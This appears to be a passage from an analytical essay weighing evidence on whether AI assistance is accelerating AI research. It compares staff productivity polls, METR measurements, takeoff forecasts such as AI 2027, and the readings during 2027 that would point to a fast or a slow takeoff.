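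In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees voted with emoji on how much AI had raised their productivity. Those using the most capable internal model in October 2026 put the increase at about 12 times on average, twice what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats these polls as very weak evidence. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, it had criticised the report's reliance on a staff survey because of the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing.

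A twelvefold gain in personal productivity could be consistent with a doubling of overall progress, because Cotra estimates that doubling the overall pace takes about ten times as much research labour. But both figures are rough, so their agreement is weak confirmation, and the staff may be overestimating their gains, as the developers in METR's trial did. Brinsa adds that an experiment set up in an afternoon can still have to wait for a training run, and that ten quick experiments can all fail.

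Benchmarks avoid the problem of self-assessment, but they consist mostly of checkable tasks, which AI can practise most easily. If AI improves twice as fast on these tasks and no faster on everything else, a benchmark index will show the rate of progress doubling. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) considers METR's central finding significant but says it is unclear how well it applies to more complex work. For a takeoff estimate, progress on checkable tasks is a fairly good guide to how much AI can help with programming and well-defined experiments, but a poor guide to how soon it will far surpass people at most other work.

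### Forecasts and their record

The best-known detailed forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and four others published in April 2025. In the scenario, AI takes over all the coding at a fictional leading company in March 2027, and superintelligence follows by the end of that year. *AI 2027* predicted a score of 85% on the programming benchmark SWE-bench by the summer of 2025, but the best models had reached only 75% by then, as a commenter noted in a forum thread started by tdko.

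The scenario has done better since then. Mowshowitz puts METR's finding several months ahead of the scenario's timeline. METR's figure has to be converted for this comparison, because it covers progress from all causes, while *AI 2027* describes the speed of algorithmic progress. If algorithms and training compute each supplied half of past progress, as in Cotra's example, a 1.9-fold overall pace implies that algorithms are improving 2.8 times as fast. The scenario has AI roughly tripling algorithmic progress in January 2027, so October's figure would be slightly ahead of schedule. With METR's lower estimate of 1.4, algorithms would be improving only 1.8 times as fast, and the scenario's dates would be too early.

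Some forecasters were too cautious. Mowshowitz recalls that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI progress to be only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast in 2026. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration either. Within 18 months, people who follow the subject closely had been too optimistic about one benchmark and too cautious about the overall pace.

| Forecast or target | Event | Date |
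|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* scenario | AI does all the coding at a leading company | March 2027 |
| Todd's extrapolation | Claude leads Anthropic's research | Mid-2027 |
| Todd's extrapolation | AI research at Anthropic is close to fully automated | Plausibly the end of 2027 |
| *AI 2027* scenario | Superintelligence | December 2027 |
| OpenAI's target | An AI researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment | March 2028 |
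| AI Futures Project's model | AI can replace a company's whole coding staff | 2028 to 2049, depending on one parameter |
| METR's simple model | AI does 99% of AI research | About 2032 |

Most of these dates are estimates of when takeoff might start, and only *AI 2027* also gives a date for its end. The dates are also for different events. An AI that writes all of a company's code may still need people to choose its experiments, so the forecasts with the earliest and latest dates in the table disagree less than they seem to.

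Todd extrapolated the share of Anthropic's research that AI does with only broad supervision, which rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. If the share keeps growing by five percentage points a month, it will reach 100% in November 2027. But new technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, in which the ratio of automated to unautomated work grows by a constant factor each month. That ratio doubled about every month between March and August. At the same rate, AI would do 90% of the work by January 2027 and 99% by April. Two measurements aren't enough to tell which curve is right, and neither curve accounts for the possibility that the last tasks are much harder than the first.

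In Christiano's 2018 schedule, the second doubling of research speed takes six months and the third takes three. If the first doubling came in October 2026, research would be four times as fast as before by April 2027 and eight times as fast by July. The dates would be earlier if we counted only algorithmic progress, which may already have more than doubled in speed. METR's data do not yet cover enough time to test the second doubling.

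AI researchers are divided about whether takeoff would be fast. In late 2023, AI Impacts and its collaborators surveyed researchers who had published at leading conferences for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked about the argument that once AI does nearly all research and development, it will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI, and that this feedback could make progress more than ten times as fast within five years. Just over half of respondents gave the argument at least about even odds of being broadly right. The survey predates reasoning models and was done before companies handed much of their research to AI, so it is better evidence of how experts judge the argument than of what they would now forecast.

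### Readings to look for in 2027

Another measurement of Anthropic's pace by METR's method would be the most informative. At the current slope, AECI rises by about seven points every three months. If progress became four times as fast as before October 2025, it would rise by about 15 points over the same period. METR's chart includes two unreleased models that differ by only 1.6 or 1.7 points from public models of the same date, so a change this large should show within two quarters if Anthropic keeps publishing the scores.

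The table compares readings that would support a takeoff of about a year or less with readings that would support one of several years or more.

| What to measure during 2027 | Evidence for a fast path | Evidence for a slow path |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pace, compared with its pace before October 2025 | About four times by spring, and higher by summer | Still about twice, or falling |
| Pace at other leading developers | OpenAI speeds up a second time and Google begins to, each after handing more research to AI | Each company speeds up only once, after changing its training method |
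| Share of research that AI does with only broad supervision | Grows quickly, and new models improve faster as it does | Levels off, or grows without making new models improve faster |
| Work that is hard to check, such as freelance projects | Success rates climb towards those of professionals soon after gains in programming | Success rates stay far behind programming and mathematics |
| New evidence on limits | METR or another evaluator again finds none for the following year | An evaluator finds that compute or data is already holding research back |

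The readings are most useful together. A rise in Anthropic's pace alone could come from another new training method. If the pace rises at several companies, and most at those where AI has taken over the most research, AI's help is a much more likely cause. Low readings could also come from companies deliberately slowing their research, so we would need to know whether they had the models and chips to go faster.

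Even a fourfold pace in the spring could be a burst that soon fades. The next measurement would help show whether it was, because the pace would reach eightfold by July on Christiano's schedule but would have fallen back below fourfold if a burst were already fading.
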